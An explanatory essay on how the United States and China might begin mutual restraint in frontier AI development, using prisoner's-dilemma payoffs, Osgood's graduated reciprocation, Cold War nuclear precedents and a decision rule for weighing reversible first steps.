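# Low-risk reversible first steps toward reciprocal restraint between AI powers

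## Why neither AI power wants to hold back first

Reciprocal restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means that two rival powers each limit what they build or deploy, on the understanding that the other does the same. Scholars and officials discuss it mainly for the United States and China. As has long been true in arms control, the side that limits itself first may fall behind a rival that never follows. One answer is a strategy that the psychologist Charles Osgood called graduated reciprocation, in which a government announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out, and enlarges it only if the rival responds in kind. Which steps could work depends on what deters each government from moving first, which is partly its incentives and partly how close the race is.

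The race is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies train them on enormous quantities of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips. The models can write software, do mathematics and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These skills help attackers as well as defenders, since a model that finds a security hole for a company to repair can find the same hole for a thief. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the American side, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among others on the Chinese. Spending differs greatly between the two countries. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with plans by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend a combined $650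 billion.

### The first-mover problem

Suppose the American and Chinese governments can each either hold back or race. Each cell below gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that if China holds back, the United States scores 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The United States scores higher by racing in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a promise does not change the scores. Going first does not solve it either, because if one government visibly holds back,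 its rival still scores 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back too.

Holding back can be the better choice if the two sides face this decision repeatedly and each holds back until its rival races, then races in every later round. A government gives the next round a weight w relative to the present one, where w is between 0 and 1 and is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Holding back forever is then worth 3/(1 − w). Racing now yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good as racing when w is ½ or more.

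That condition can easily fail with AI. If the prize for racing alone rises from 5 to 9, the required weight rises from ½ to ¾. A government that expects the winner to stay ahead permanently sees the race as close to a single round, so its w is near zero. Repetition also doesn't get cooperation started, because two sides that each expect the other to race will keep racing. Small steps help somewhat with both problems. They shorten each round, which raises w because the next round comes sooner, and they limit what the first mover loses if the rival does not respond.

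A belief that racing is itself dangerous alters the payoffs directly. Imagine that any racing, by either side, brings a risk of disaster that costs both countries 3 points on average, and that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the cells where someone races gives a different game:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
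| **US races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each government now does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 3 and racing yields 2. If the rival races, racing yields −2 and holding back yields −3. With these numbers, the United States does better to hold back if it thinks the odds are better than even that China will too. (If a second racer added more than one further point of danger, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.) But both governments have to fear disaster. If only one does, it must expect its rival to race, and so it races too.

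Experts disagree about which table describes the world. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) collects sharply different views. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances, which points to the second table. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, murky period in which each state misjudges what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. James Fearon questions the size of the prize. He argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could still retaliate. If that is right, the temptation to race is smaller than talk of a decisive victory implies, and so is the loss from coming second. But Karl Mueller points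 out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, correctly or not. A government that believes the prize is decisive will act on that belief even if Fearon is right.

### The security dilemma

Neither power has to be greedy to be unwilling to hold back first. In what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950, a state takes measures to protect itself, and its rival arms in reply because it cannot be sure those measures are only protective. The first state takes the reply as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up less safe than when they started. The dilemma is worst where defensive and offensive preparations look alike. AI is close to an extreme case, since the same chips and much the same software can serve a hospital, a bank and an air force. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, describe AI as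 lying in a "dead zone" for arms control because an inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell military from civilian uses. Few governments would allow that, so each side has to guess how the other is using AI.

### Restraint and confidence-building

Diplomats have two kinds of tools for such a situation, restraint measures and confidence-building measures, and public discussion of AI often confuses them. A restraint measure limits what a state or company builds, deploys or does with AI. Examples include postponing the training of a more powerful model and keeping AI out of a particular weapon. A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding or mistrust but leaves both sides free to build what they like. A hotline is the standard example.

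Most of the steps proposed so far between the United States and China are confidence-building measures, and they do not slow AI development. The two governments could adopt nearly all of them without delaying the training of their next models.

Whether confidence-building measures are worth having depends on the game. In the first table, played once, better information is useless, because racing is the best choice whatever the rival intends. In the second, a government's best choice changes if new information raises its estimate from a 40% to a 60% chance that the rival will hold back. Repeated play lies somewhere between the two. A simple channel of communication can then stop one side from mistaking an accident for a betrayal and ending cooperation that both still wanted. The case for beginning with confidence-building therefore assumes that at least some people in both capitals already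 regard an unlimited race as dangerous, or expect to deal with each other for a long time.

### The rivalry in late 2026

Most estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. The leading American labs keep the parameters of their best models private. Chinese labs, with some exceptions, have published the details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China. The lag between the best open-weight model and the best closed one is therefore a rough proxy for China's lag behind the United States.

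That lag was about three months on December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

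Such figures depend on the dates and the index used. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterward. But Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on October 23. Counting from that date shortens the lag at launch to 52 days. On another index, which Willison quoted, Kimi scored 55 that day, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

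Open-weight models trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity, where the military stakes are plainer, than in general ability. In an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured slightly older Chinese models in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects findings that put the gap in general ability at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

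Comparisons of Chinese and American models, whether open or closed, tend to give longer lags. TIME reported an Epoch AI average of seven months, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), gave six to nine. All the measured lags are uncertain because, as Raschka mentions, a lab may have reached a given score privately well before releasing anything. If American companies delay their releases more than Chinese ones do, the real American lead is longer than the public one, and neither government can easily find out by how much.

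The gap in computing power is far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the largest AI data centers in China, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the buildings' cooling units from satellite images, calculated how much computing equipment those units could support, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

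A single site doesn't represent a whole country, and Wang puts the national ratio at roughly seven to one in America's favour. The gap in the supply of new chips looks even wider. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, which works under American export controls, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed a five-to-one American advantage in chips but a Chinese lag of only three to six months. It explained the short lag by how companies divide the chips among themselves. Google, probably the best-supplied American firm, had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. Building the strongest model depends on how much computing power a single project can bring together, so China could narrow or even close the gap by pooling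 its chips better than the United States does.

### What a lead of months means for the side that goes first

A unilateral three-month pause would use up the United States' 93-day lead if China carried on at its present pace. This is the simplest reason why American officials resist going first with anything large. A measure that delayed American labs by one week would use up only about a thirteenth of the lead on Raschka's figure, and less than half that share on the cyber figure. Even these estimates probably overstate the loss, because Chinese developers seem to have kept up partly by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, and they would have less to copy if American labs stopped.

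China is reluctant to hold back first because it is behind. If it trails by three months, pausing for three months on its own would double the gap to six, and it would struggle to catch up with far fewer chips. Chinese officials may also suspect that an American call for mutual restraint is meant to preserve the American lead. That suspicion has some basis, since the side with more chips would be better placed when an equal pause ended.

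Uncertainty about the size of America's lead makes both governments more cautious. An American planner who has read estimates of three to nine months will tend to plan for three, and a Chinese planner for nine or more. Each then sees less room for a generous first move than the evidence warrants. Steps that don't affect the pace of development avoid this problem, which largely explains why they dominate the proposals.

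Five kinds of step could come first. Statements on human control of weapons commit governments to keep people in charge of certain decisions, especially the use of nuclear weapons. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government can warn the other of a serious event involving AI. In joint safety research, scientists from both countries work together to make AI systems safer, though this could also help the rival build more powerful ones. Shared safety tests let each side use or check the other's findings about a model's dangerous capabilities. Company commitments are public promises by developers, for instance to withhold a model whose dangers they cannot contain. Of the five, these commitments come closest to restraint on AI development itself.

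## How graduated reciprocation works and where it has been tried

Osgood set out graduated reciprocation in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw the Cold War arms race as a series of unilateral moves, with each side arming in response to the other. He thought the same habit of responding in kind could lead both sides to reduce tension if one of them began making conciliatory moves. He called the method "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT.

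Osgood told a student disarmament group at Harvard in 1961 that a suitable step had to be peaceful in itself and give the other side something to copy. According to the Harvard Crimson's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), his examples included withdrawing from a few US foreign bases and making the US early-warning system work in both directions to show that the United States did not plan to strike first.

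### Osgood's rules

Osgood revised his rules. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six from his 1962 book, while his *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983) lists ten. The arms-control scholar Sarah Bidgood observes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that his later versions put much more weight on protecting the side that goes first.

That protection starts with deterrence. A government following the strategy keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack and enough conventional forces to respond to a smaller attack. Osgood regarded these forces as a secure base from which to take limited risks. The first steps are small. If the rival responds with a step of suitable size, the government can take a larger one next. Otherwise, it takes another step of about the same risk as the last.

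The steps should also vary in subject and place. A government that kept making concessions in one area, such as submarines, would weaken itself there. Repeated pressure in one area would leave the rival few ways to respond, and Osgood feared the rival would find this threatening.

The government announces each step publicly, some time before carrying it out, and describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the rival may be alarmed by a sudden move or read it as weakness. The government invites a response but leaves its form open, since an exact demand implies a threat if the rival refuses. Osgood also favored leaving it open because he believed that nothing softens an opponent's attitude as much as the opponent's own voluntary act of conciliation.

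Then the government carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. It continues with further steps for a considerable time even if the rival doesn't reciprocate, which Osgood compared to pounding steadily on a nail. He admitted that this rule annoyed most military men. The steps should also be unambiguous and easy to check, especially at first, when each side suspects the other of hiding something.

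Osgood's most demanding rule is that a government must be consistent. He thought threats and conciliatory gestures destroy each other's credibility, so the government has to change its whole policy and control it as tightly as it would a war. By this standard, an American president who offered China joint steps on AI while tightening chip export controls would not be practising GRIT.

Early critics doubted that a rival would follow. Horowitz's *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) argued that the strategy relied on the Soviet Union being willing and able to respond, and on officials behaving rationally under stress. It added that peaceful gestures can frighten people at home, such as factory workers whose jobs depend on weapons orders. Nicholas Wheeler, whose objection Bidgood cites, argued that even if the early steps succeed, a rival's honesty when little is at stake does not show that it will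 be honest when much is at stake, and that the temptation to cheat grows with the steps.

Osgood's answer was that doing nothing is also risky, and that GRIT limits the risk of each step by keeping it small. This is a good answer for the early steps, but it doesn't fully answer Wheeler's objection, because a patient cheat could match ten small steps in order to exploit the eleventh. The first mover's only real protection is never to take a step that would cause a loss it could not bear if the other side cheated, however well the earlier steps went.

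### Why tit for tat cannot start the process

Readers who know some game theory may wonder why Osgood needed so many rules when tit for tat, a much simpler strategy, does well in repeated games. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Robert Axelrod made it famous, and his book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes its success in tournaments between computer programs. In one tournament, more than sixty programs played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the first table in the previous section, and tit for tat had the highest total score.

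Tit for tat works well for two players who start with no history. But if the United States and China were already racing when both adopted it, each would keep copying the other's last move, and they would race forever for 1 point a round. Even a pair that starts out cooperating is vulnerable to accidents. If one side races once by mistake, the other races in the next round while the first returns to restraint. They then take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

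GRIT escapes the trap because the first mover keeps making conciliatory moves while the rival is still racing. It can keep going because each move is small. In that table, holding back alone yields 0 where racing would have yielded 1, so a full round of unanswered restraint loses 1 point. If losses shrink in proportion to the step, ten steps of one-tenth the size also lose 1 point in total. Mutual restraint is worth 2 points a round more than mutual racing, or 10 points if it lasts five rounds, so the ten small steps are a good bet if they have more than a 10% chance of bringing it about. The calculation fails if the rival can turn a small gain into a permanent lead, as some officials fear could happen with AI.

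### The laboratory evidence

Psychologists tested the strategy by having people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University did much of this work. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) applied Osgood's rules to such a game. Their GRIT program stated its general intentions, announced each choice before making it, and retaliated to some extent when the other player exploited it. Thirty-two groups and thirty-two individuals each played 30 rounds against either GRIT or one of three other programs, one of which used its announcements to deceive.

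In a later experiment, reported in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) compared GRIT with two simpler strategies, tit for tat and constant cooperation. They sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors, then had everyone play ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time. For the next ten rounds, the opponent used one of the three strategies. Only GRIT drew a cooperative response, and it did so from competitors as well as cooperators. The result for constant cooperation suggests that being kind was not enough by itself to get cooperation in return.

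Patchen's wider review, *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987), supports the same conclusion. It covered laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between countries. In both the experiments and the country studies, the best general policy was to reciprocate, and to add unilateral cooperative moves when both sides were stuck in competition. This is close to tit for tat, with GRIT used to start the cooperation.

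These experiments leave out much of what makes the problem hard for governments. A player in a standard prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or not, so the game cannot test the gradual enlargement of steps, the core of Osgood's proposal. The players learned at once what their opponent had done, whereas a government may never find out whether a rival has kept its word. They also had no allies, generals or voters to satisfy. Because the GRIT opponent explained itself, some of its success may have come from talking. The groups were also small if Lindskold and colleagues divided their 87 people evenly, with only about 15 for each combination of player type and strategy. The results make it plausible that clear, firm conciliation can change a suspicious player's behaviour, but historical evidence is needed to tell whether states respond similarly.

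### Kennedy's test halt, 1963

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy praised Soviet achievements in a speech at American University and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline within ten days of the speech, and within about six weeks of it they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left underground tests legal. In the following months, according to Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, each government announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, along with small troop withdrawals from the front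 lines in Central Europe.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment", and Osgood considered it the only real trial of his strategy. He noted that each side answered most of the other's moves, and that the answers were roughly proportional.

Kennedy was probably not testing GRIT deliberately. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bidgood found that Kennedy's papers include Osgood's book, but someone had mailed it to the White House, so its presence is weak evidence that Kennedy read it.

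A more serious doubt is whether the speech caused what followed. The columnist Walter Lippmann thought the peaceful end of the missile crisis had already closed the postwar era. On that view, the test ban only recorded an understanding the two powers had reached months earlier. The speech itself gives this view some support, because in it Kennedy announced that the American, Soviet and British leaders had agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. Both sides also gave up little. American scientists could keep testing underground, and missiles were already replacing the bombers that Khrushchev stopped building.

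Defenders reply that it still worked. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Bunn argues that Kennedy's test halt led directly to the treaty, and that the United States could have reversed its steps without major harm to its security. The thaw and the speech are also compatible explanations, because the better mood made Khrushchev willing to respond and the test halt gave him something specific to respond to. The speed of events after June 10 fits that account, given that test-ban talks had dragged on since 1958. But on that account, 1963 is evidence for what unilateral steps can do in an improving relationship, and little evidence for what they can do in a hostile one.

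Etzioni gives several reasons why the exchange stalled that autumn. Khrushchev began to offer initiatives of his own, and Washington found that it had to keep answering them or spoil the mood. Officials worried that public hopes were running too high, West Germany objected bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Bunn disputes how much stopped and says that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Lyndon Johnson. Either way, a government that starts such a process should expect to receive proposals it didn't choose and to need its allies' support when they come.

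### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice to persist more closely, but got much less in return. In July 1985, a few months after taking power, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States did the same. He renewed the halt four times without an American response. It lasted about 19 months, until an American test in February 1987, and the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that period.

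*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) gives the fullest account of why President Ronald Reagan's government refused. The study, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, draws on declassified records. The United States was partway through building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a joint halt would stop the Americans from catching up. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. They had some grounds for this, since Soviet papers from 1986 discuss how test limits could hold back American work on space weapons. Others remembered that Khrushchev had abruptly ended an earlier Soviet moratorium in 1961.

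The announcement did not help, because Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on July 28 and went public the next day, which American officials took as a sign that he wanted publicity more than an agreement. Within a day of his offer they hurried out their own, inviting Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada. The Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction, so each government had treated the other's conciliatory gesture as propaganda.

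In December 1985 Gorbachev tried to answer the doubts by offering to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt, and Time reported that the Reagan administration suddenly began listening. That month, however, Reagan decided that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. When Gorbachev extended the halt again in August 1986, he challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that he was speaking mainly to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

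The moratorium followed Osgood's rules on patience and follow-through better than his rule on inviting a response. Gorbachev asked specifically for an end to American testing, the response that conflicted most with Reagan's weapons plans. A smaller or more open request might have worked better, since the American offer of test-site visits shows that Washington was willing to do something.

Defenders point to what happened later. Experts from the two countries held six meetings on nuclear testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and full negotiations began that winter. In 1988 the two sides visited each other's test sites and conducted a joint experiment in measuring explosions, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill quote, believes that Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western distrust. That is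 plausible but hard to prove, because Gorbachev was changing much else in Soviet policy at the same time. The Soviet Union bore the disadvantages of the step immediately, while any benefits took years to arrive.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

The exchange of autumn 1991 went further than anything in 1963. In August, Communist hardliners had detained Gorbachev in an attempted coup, and American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On September 27 President George H.W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts and invited Gorbachev to make similar ones. Gorbachev replied eight days later. The table compares their main pledges, as Bidgood and Revill list them. START is the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two presidents had signed in July.

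| | Bush, September 27 | Gorbachev, October 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-range weapons on land** | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, missile warheads and nuclear mines |
| **Short-range weapons at sea** | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines, and destroy many | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines, and destroy some |
| **Bombers** | Take off alert | Take off alert and store their weapons |
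| **Long-range land-based missiles** | Take off alert those due to go under START | Take 503 off alert |
| **New weapons** | Cancel two mobile missiles and two short-range missiles for aircraft | Stop work on a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush announced further cuts on January 28, 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of an independent Russia, followed the next day. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018), the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction ever in so short a time.

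Bush did not make his cuts depend on a response. Koch writes that the only American proposals to require one were those for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty. Bush departed from Osgood's plan in other ways. His opening move was huge, although Osgood had warned against starting with a large and sudden one. He also gave very little notice, telling Gorbachev and the closest American allies only hours before he spoke on television. Gorbachev had given Reagan about a day in 1985, so advance warning cannot explain why Bush's offer succeeded and Gorbachev's failed. Bush did telephone Gorbachev personally, but the two had dealt with each other for six years.

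Both leaders also had their own reasons to cut. The US Navy was already interested in taking nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and Bush faced a federal deficit of $200 billion. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine and needed convincing before they would support a positive response. It is hard to see what would have prompted the Soviet cuts that October without Bush's announcement.

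Critics of the 1991 pledges point out that neither side agreed to inspections and that no treaty has ever limited the short-range weapons the pledges covered. American officials later accused Russia of keeping ground-force nuclear warheads that it had promised to eliminate, and without inspectors nobody could settle the question. Defenders answer that a treaty would have taken years, and the Soviet state had only three months left. The pledges also helped prepare the way for START II and for American help in securing Russian weapons. Gorbachev's first test halt had not led the United States to stop testing, but his new one encouraged Congress to pass a one-year halt, which became law in October 1992. The United States has kept to a moratorium ever since.

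A rival can fake its response. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States began destroying its stocks in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted laboratory. The Soviet government joined a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States could withstand the deception because its military had seen little use for germ weapons and still had its nuclear arsenal. Nixon's step also contributed to the treaty, which remains in force. The case is still worrying for AI, because a data center's work is at least as hard to identify from outside as a laboratory's.

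### When the strategy has worked

All these cases involve the same two states, and nearly all concern nuclear weapons, so the conditions they suggest are best treated as hypotheses. Each condition can still be used to assess a proposed step on AI.

1. *The rival can respond without giving up something it is still racing to get.* Reagan would have had to interrupt a weapons programme, whereas by 1991 both sides had largely finished theirs. Bidgood and Revill infer that unilateral steps may work better once weapons development has levelled off. AI development has done nothing of the kind, which counts heavily against opening with limits on the models themselves.

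2. *The first mover can afford to be ignored for a long time.* Gorbachev waited 19 months and never got the matching halt he asked for. A step that would do serious damage if it went unanswered for two years is a poor opening move.

3. *The rival can check that the step has happened.* Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and missing missiles leave empty launchers. Promises about warheads in storage left room for decades of argument.

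4. *Someone in the rival's government gains by responding.* Soviet officials who distrusted Bush could still see the savings. A proposal to Beijing needs a comparable benefit for at least one powerful group there.

5. *The two governments already have some working trust, or build it privately first.* The quick responses of 1963 and 1991 came while relations were improving. Osgood designed his strategy for enemies, yet it has worked best between governments that were ceasing to be enemies. A more recent attempt fits the pattern. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea, but China and Russia voted against it.

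6. *The step costs enough for the rival to believe it.* American officials thought that Gorbachev had given up tests he no longer needed. Bush gave up whole classes of weapons.

A government's first step has to convince the other side, but it also has to do the government little harm if the other side ignores it. These aims conflict because the steps that risk the least are also the easiest to dismiss. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a response to choose steps that involve sacrifice and are difficult to reverse. Bunn, by contrast, sees it as a strength of Kennedy's steps that the United States could have reversed them with little loss.

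## What makes a restraint measure reversible

A restraint measure is reversible if the government or company that took it can stop and return to its earlier policy. It is recoverable if that side can make up its losses when the rival exploits the measure. Measures often have one property without the other. A lab that publishes a training method can stop publishing the next day, but engineers abroad who have read the paper can still use the method. Congress might need years to repeal a law that makes companies report their safety tests, but the law might set the country back very little in the AI race.

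### Five kinds of loss

A lab that pauses a training run can save the model's parameters and continue later from the same point, so a pause is easy to end. The lab can't get the lost months back, but it may make up part of the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab that needs 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. The lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is training anything, so after a 12-month pause at the start it has four times as much. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the lab resumes at twice its original speed and finishes 5.2 months late instead of 12.

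The first advances after the pause still arrive almost a year late, which gives a rival time to pull ahead. The lab also has to keep buying chips for models it has agreed not to train, and its investors may refuse to pay for those chips.

How fast a rival closes the gap depends on how it has been keeping up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it approaches. It catches up after

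T = ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is the ratio of that learning to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Gan borrows two judgments from the AI Futures Project: that the follower is about six months behind, and that it would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. Together they imply that roughly 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The year is therefore an assumption that the model explains, and should not be mistaken for a forecast. The cushion also shrinks quickly when the lead is short. With the same δ and a lead of three months, about what Raschka measured, the formula gives just under four months.

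Disclosing knowledge is the clearest example of a step that a power can stop but not undo. Publishing a method saves a rival the months it would have needed to find the idea, and later secrecy cannot reverse that. Joint research can also leak knowledge without anyone publishing it. The loss is limited, however, because the rival gains little from the disclosure after the point when it would have found the method itself.

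Releasing a model's weights, its trained parameters, gives away more. The company can take down the download page, but every existing copy still works, and whoever holds one has avoided the cost of training. The competitive loss fades when newer models appear, but the danger may last longer. For example, a model that can help a thief break into a hospital's network can keep doing so until the hospital repairs its defences.

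A long pause can also cause a lab to lose the staff and computing capacity it would need to restart. Engineers with nothing to train take other jobs, perhaps with a competitor, and the company may lease its idle chips to customers on contracts that run for years. The lab can hire new people and buy more chips, but recovery is slow because new teams need time to learn to work together. The loss depends heavily on the length of the pause, and hardly anyone would resign over a pause of one week.

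How easily a legal commitment can be reversed depends on its wording. The Limited Test Ban Treaty let any party withdraw on three months' notice, which Time's *To Govern Is to Choose* lists among the arguments for the treaty. A president can usually revoke an executive order in a day, but repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress. A request without legal force is less binding still. In 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, because the US government asked it to, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). An executive order from the same period recognised the risks of frontier models but did not specify who could order a company to halt a deployment. A delay like OpenAI's is about as reversible as restraint can be, since it leaves the finished model on the company's servers, ready for release, and creates no obligation to delay the next one.

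Reputation may take longest to recover. American officials were still thinking of Khrushchev's return to nuclear testing in 1961 when they turned down Gorbachev's moratorium 24 years later. Even a government whose rival has cheated can damage its reputation by ending a restraint measure if other countries cannot see the evidence. A president who restarted a paused AI project because of secret intelligence about Chinese training runs would have to ask allies to accept the reason without proof.

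### A simple decision rule

A government deciding whether to go first has to weigh these losses against the chance of success. Let p be the chance that the rival takes a matching step, and B the benefit if it does. If the rival exploits the step instead, the first mover loses k a month during the d months it needs to detect this and the r months it needs to recover. It also suffers a permanent loss, I. On average the step is worth taking if

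pB > (1 − p)(k(d + r) + I).

As an invented example, let B be 10, k be 0.5, d be 3 and r be 1. If exploited, the first mover loses 0.5 a month for four months, or 2 in total. If none of the loss is permanent, the step is worth taking when p is above 17%. Adding a permanent loss of 5 raises the total to 7 and the break-even chance to 41%, so the first mover needs more than twice as much confidence in an equally trustworthy rival.

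The table shows the break-even chance for other values, with B, k and r unchanged.

| Permanent loss | Detection in 1 month | Detection in 3 months | Detection in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 9% | 17% | 39% |
| **5** | 38% | 41% | 53% |
| **10** | 52% | 55% | 62% |

Fast detection helps the first mover far more when it can recover everything it gave up than when it cannot. Better monitoring can therefore make a pause much safer, but it does little to reduce the risk of releasing model weights, which cannot be recalled.

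The rule treats every month of exploitation as equally bad, which is wrong if the rival overtakes. In Gan's model of a joint pause, a government that discovers cheating has to restart before the cheat reaches the level at which the honest side froze its own work, so d + r has to be shorter than the catch-up time. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and a cheat with more chips catches up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A government that needed ten months to notice cheating would have two months to spare on the first day of the pause, but would be too late a year on. The four months in the worked example are shorter than all three of these catch-up times, but longer than the just under four months that a three-month lead implies.

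Gan points out that in the same model, a leader overtaken by a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone first after restarting, because it does research much faster. The follower's temporary lead still matters if a government could use it before the leader catches up, for instance to break into its rival's military networks.

Recovery also requires the government to be willing to restart. In Gan's worked example, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing again and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. But racing again brings back the danger of a two-sided race, and a country that feared this enough would prefer to stay behind. A rival that knew this could cheat without expecting the country to resume racing. The governments most worried about AI may therefore have the most trouble convincing others that their pauses are reversible.

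### Why a safe step may say little

The decision rule treats p as fixed, although the choice of step affects it. A suspicious rival asks whether a government with bad intentions would have taken the same step, and it usually would have if the step requires giving up almost nothing.

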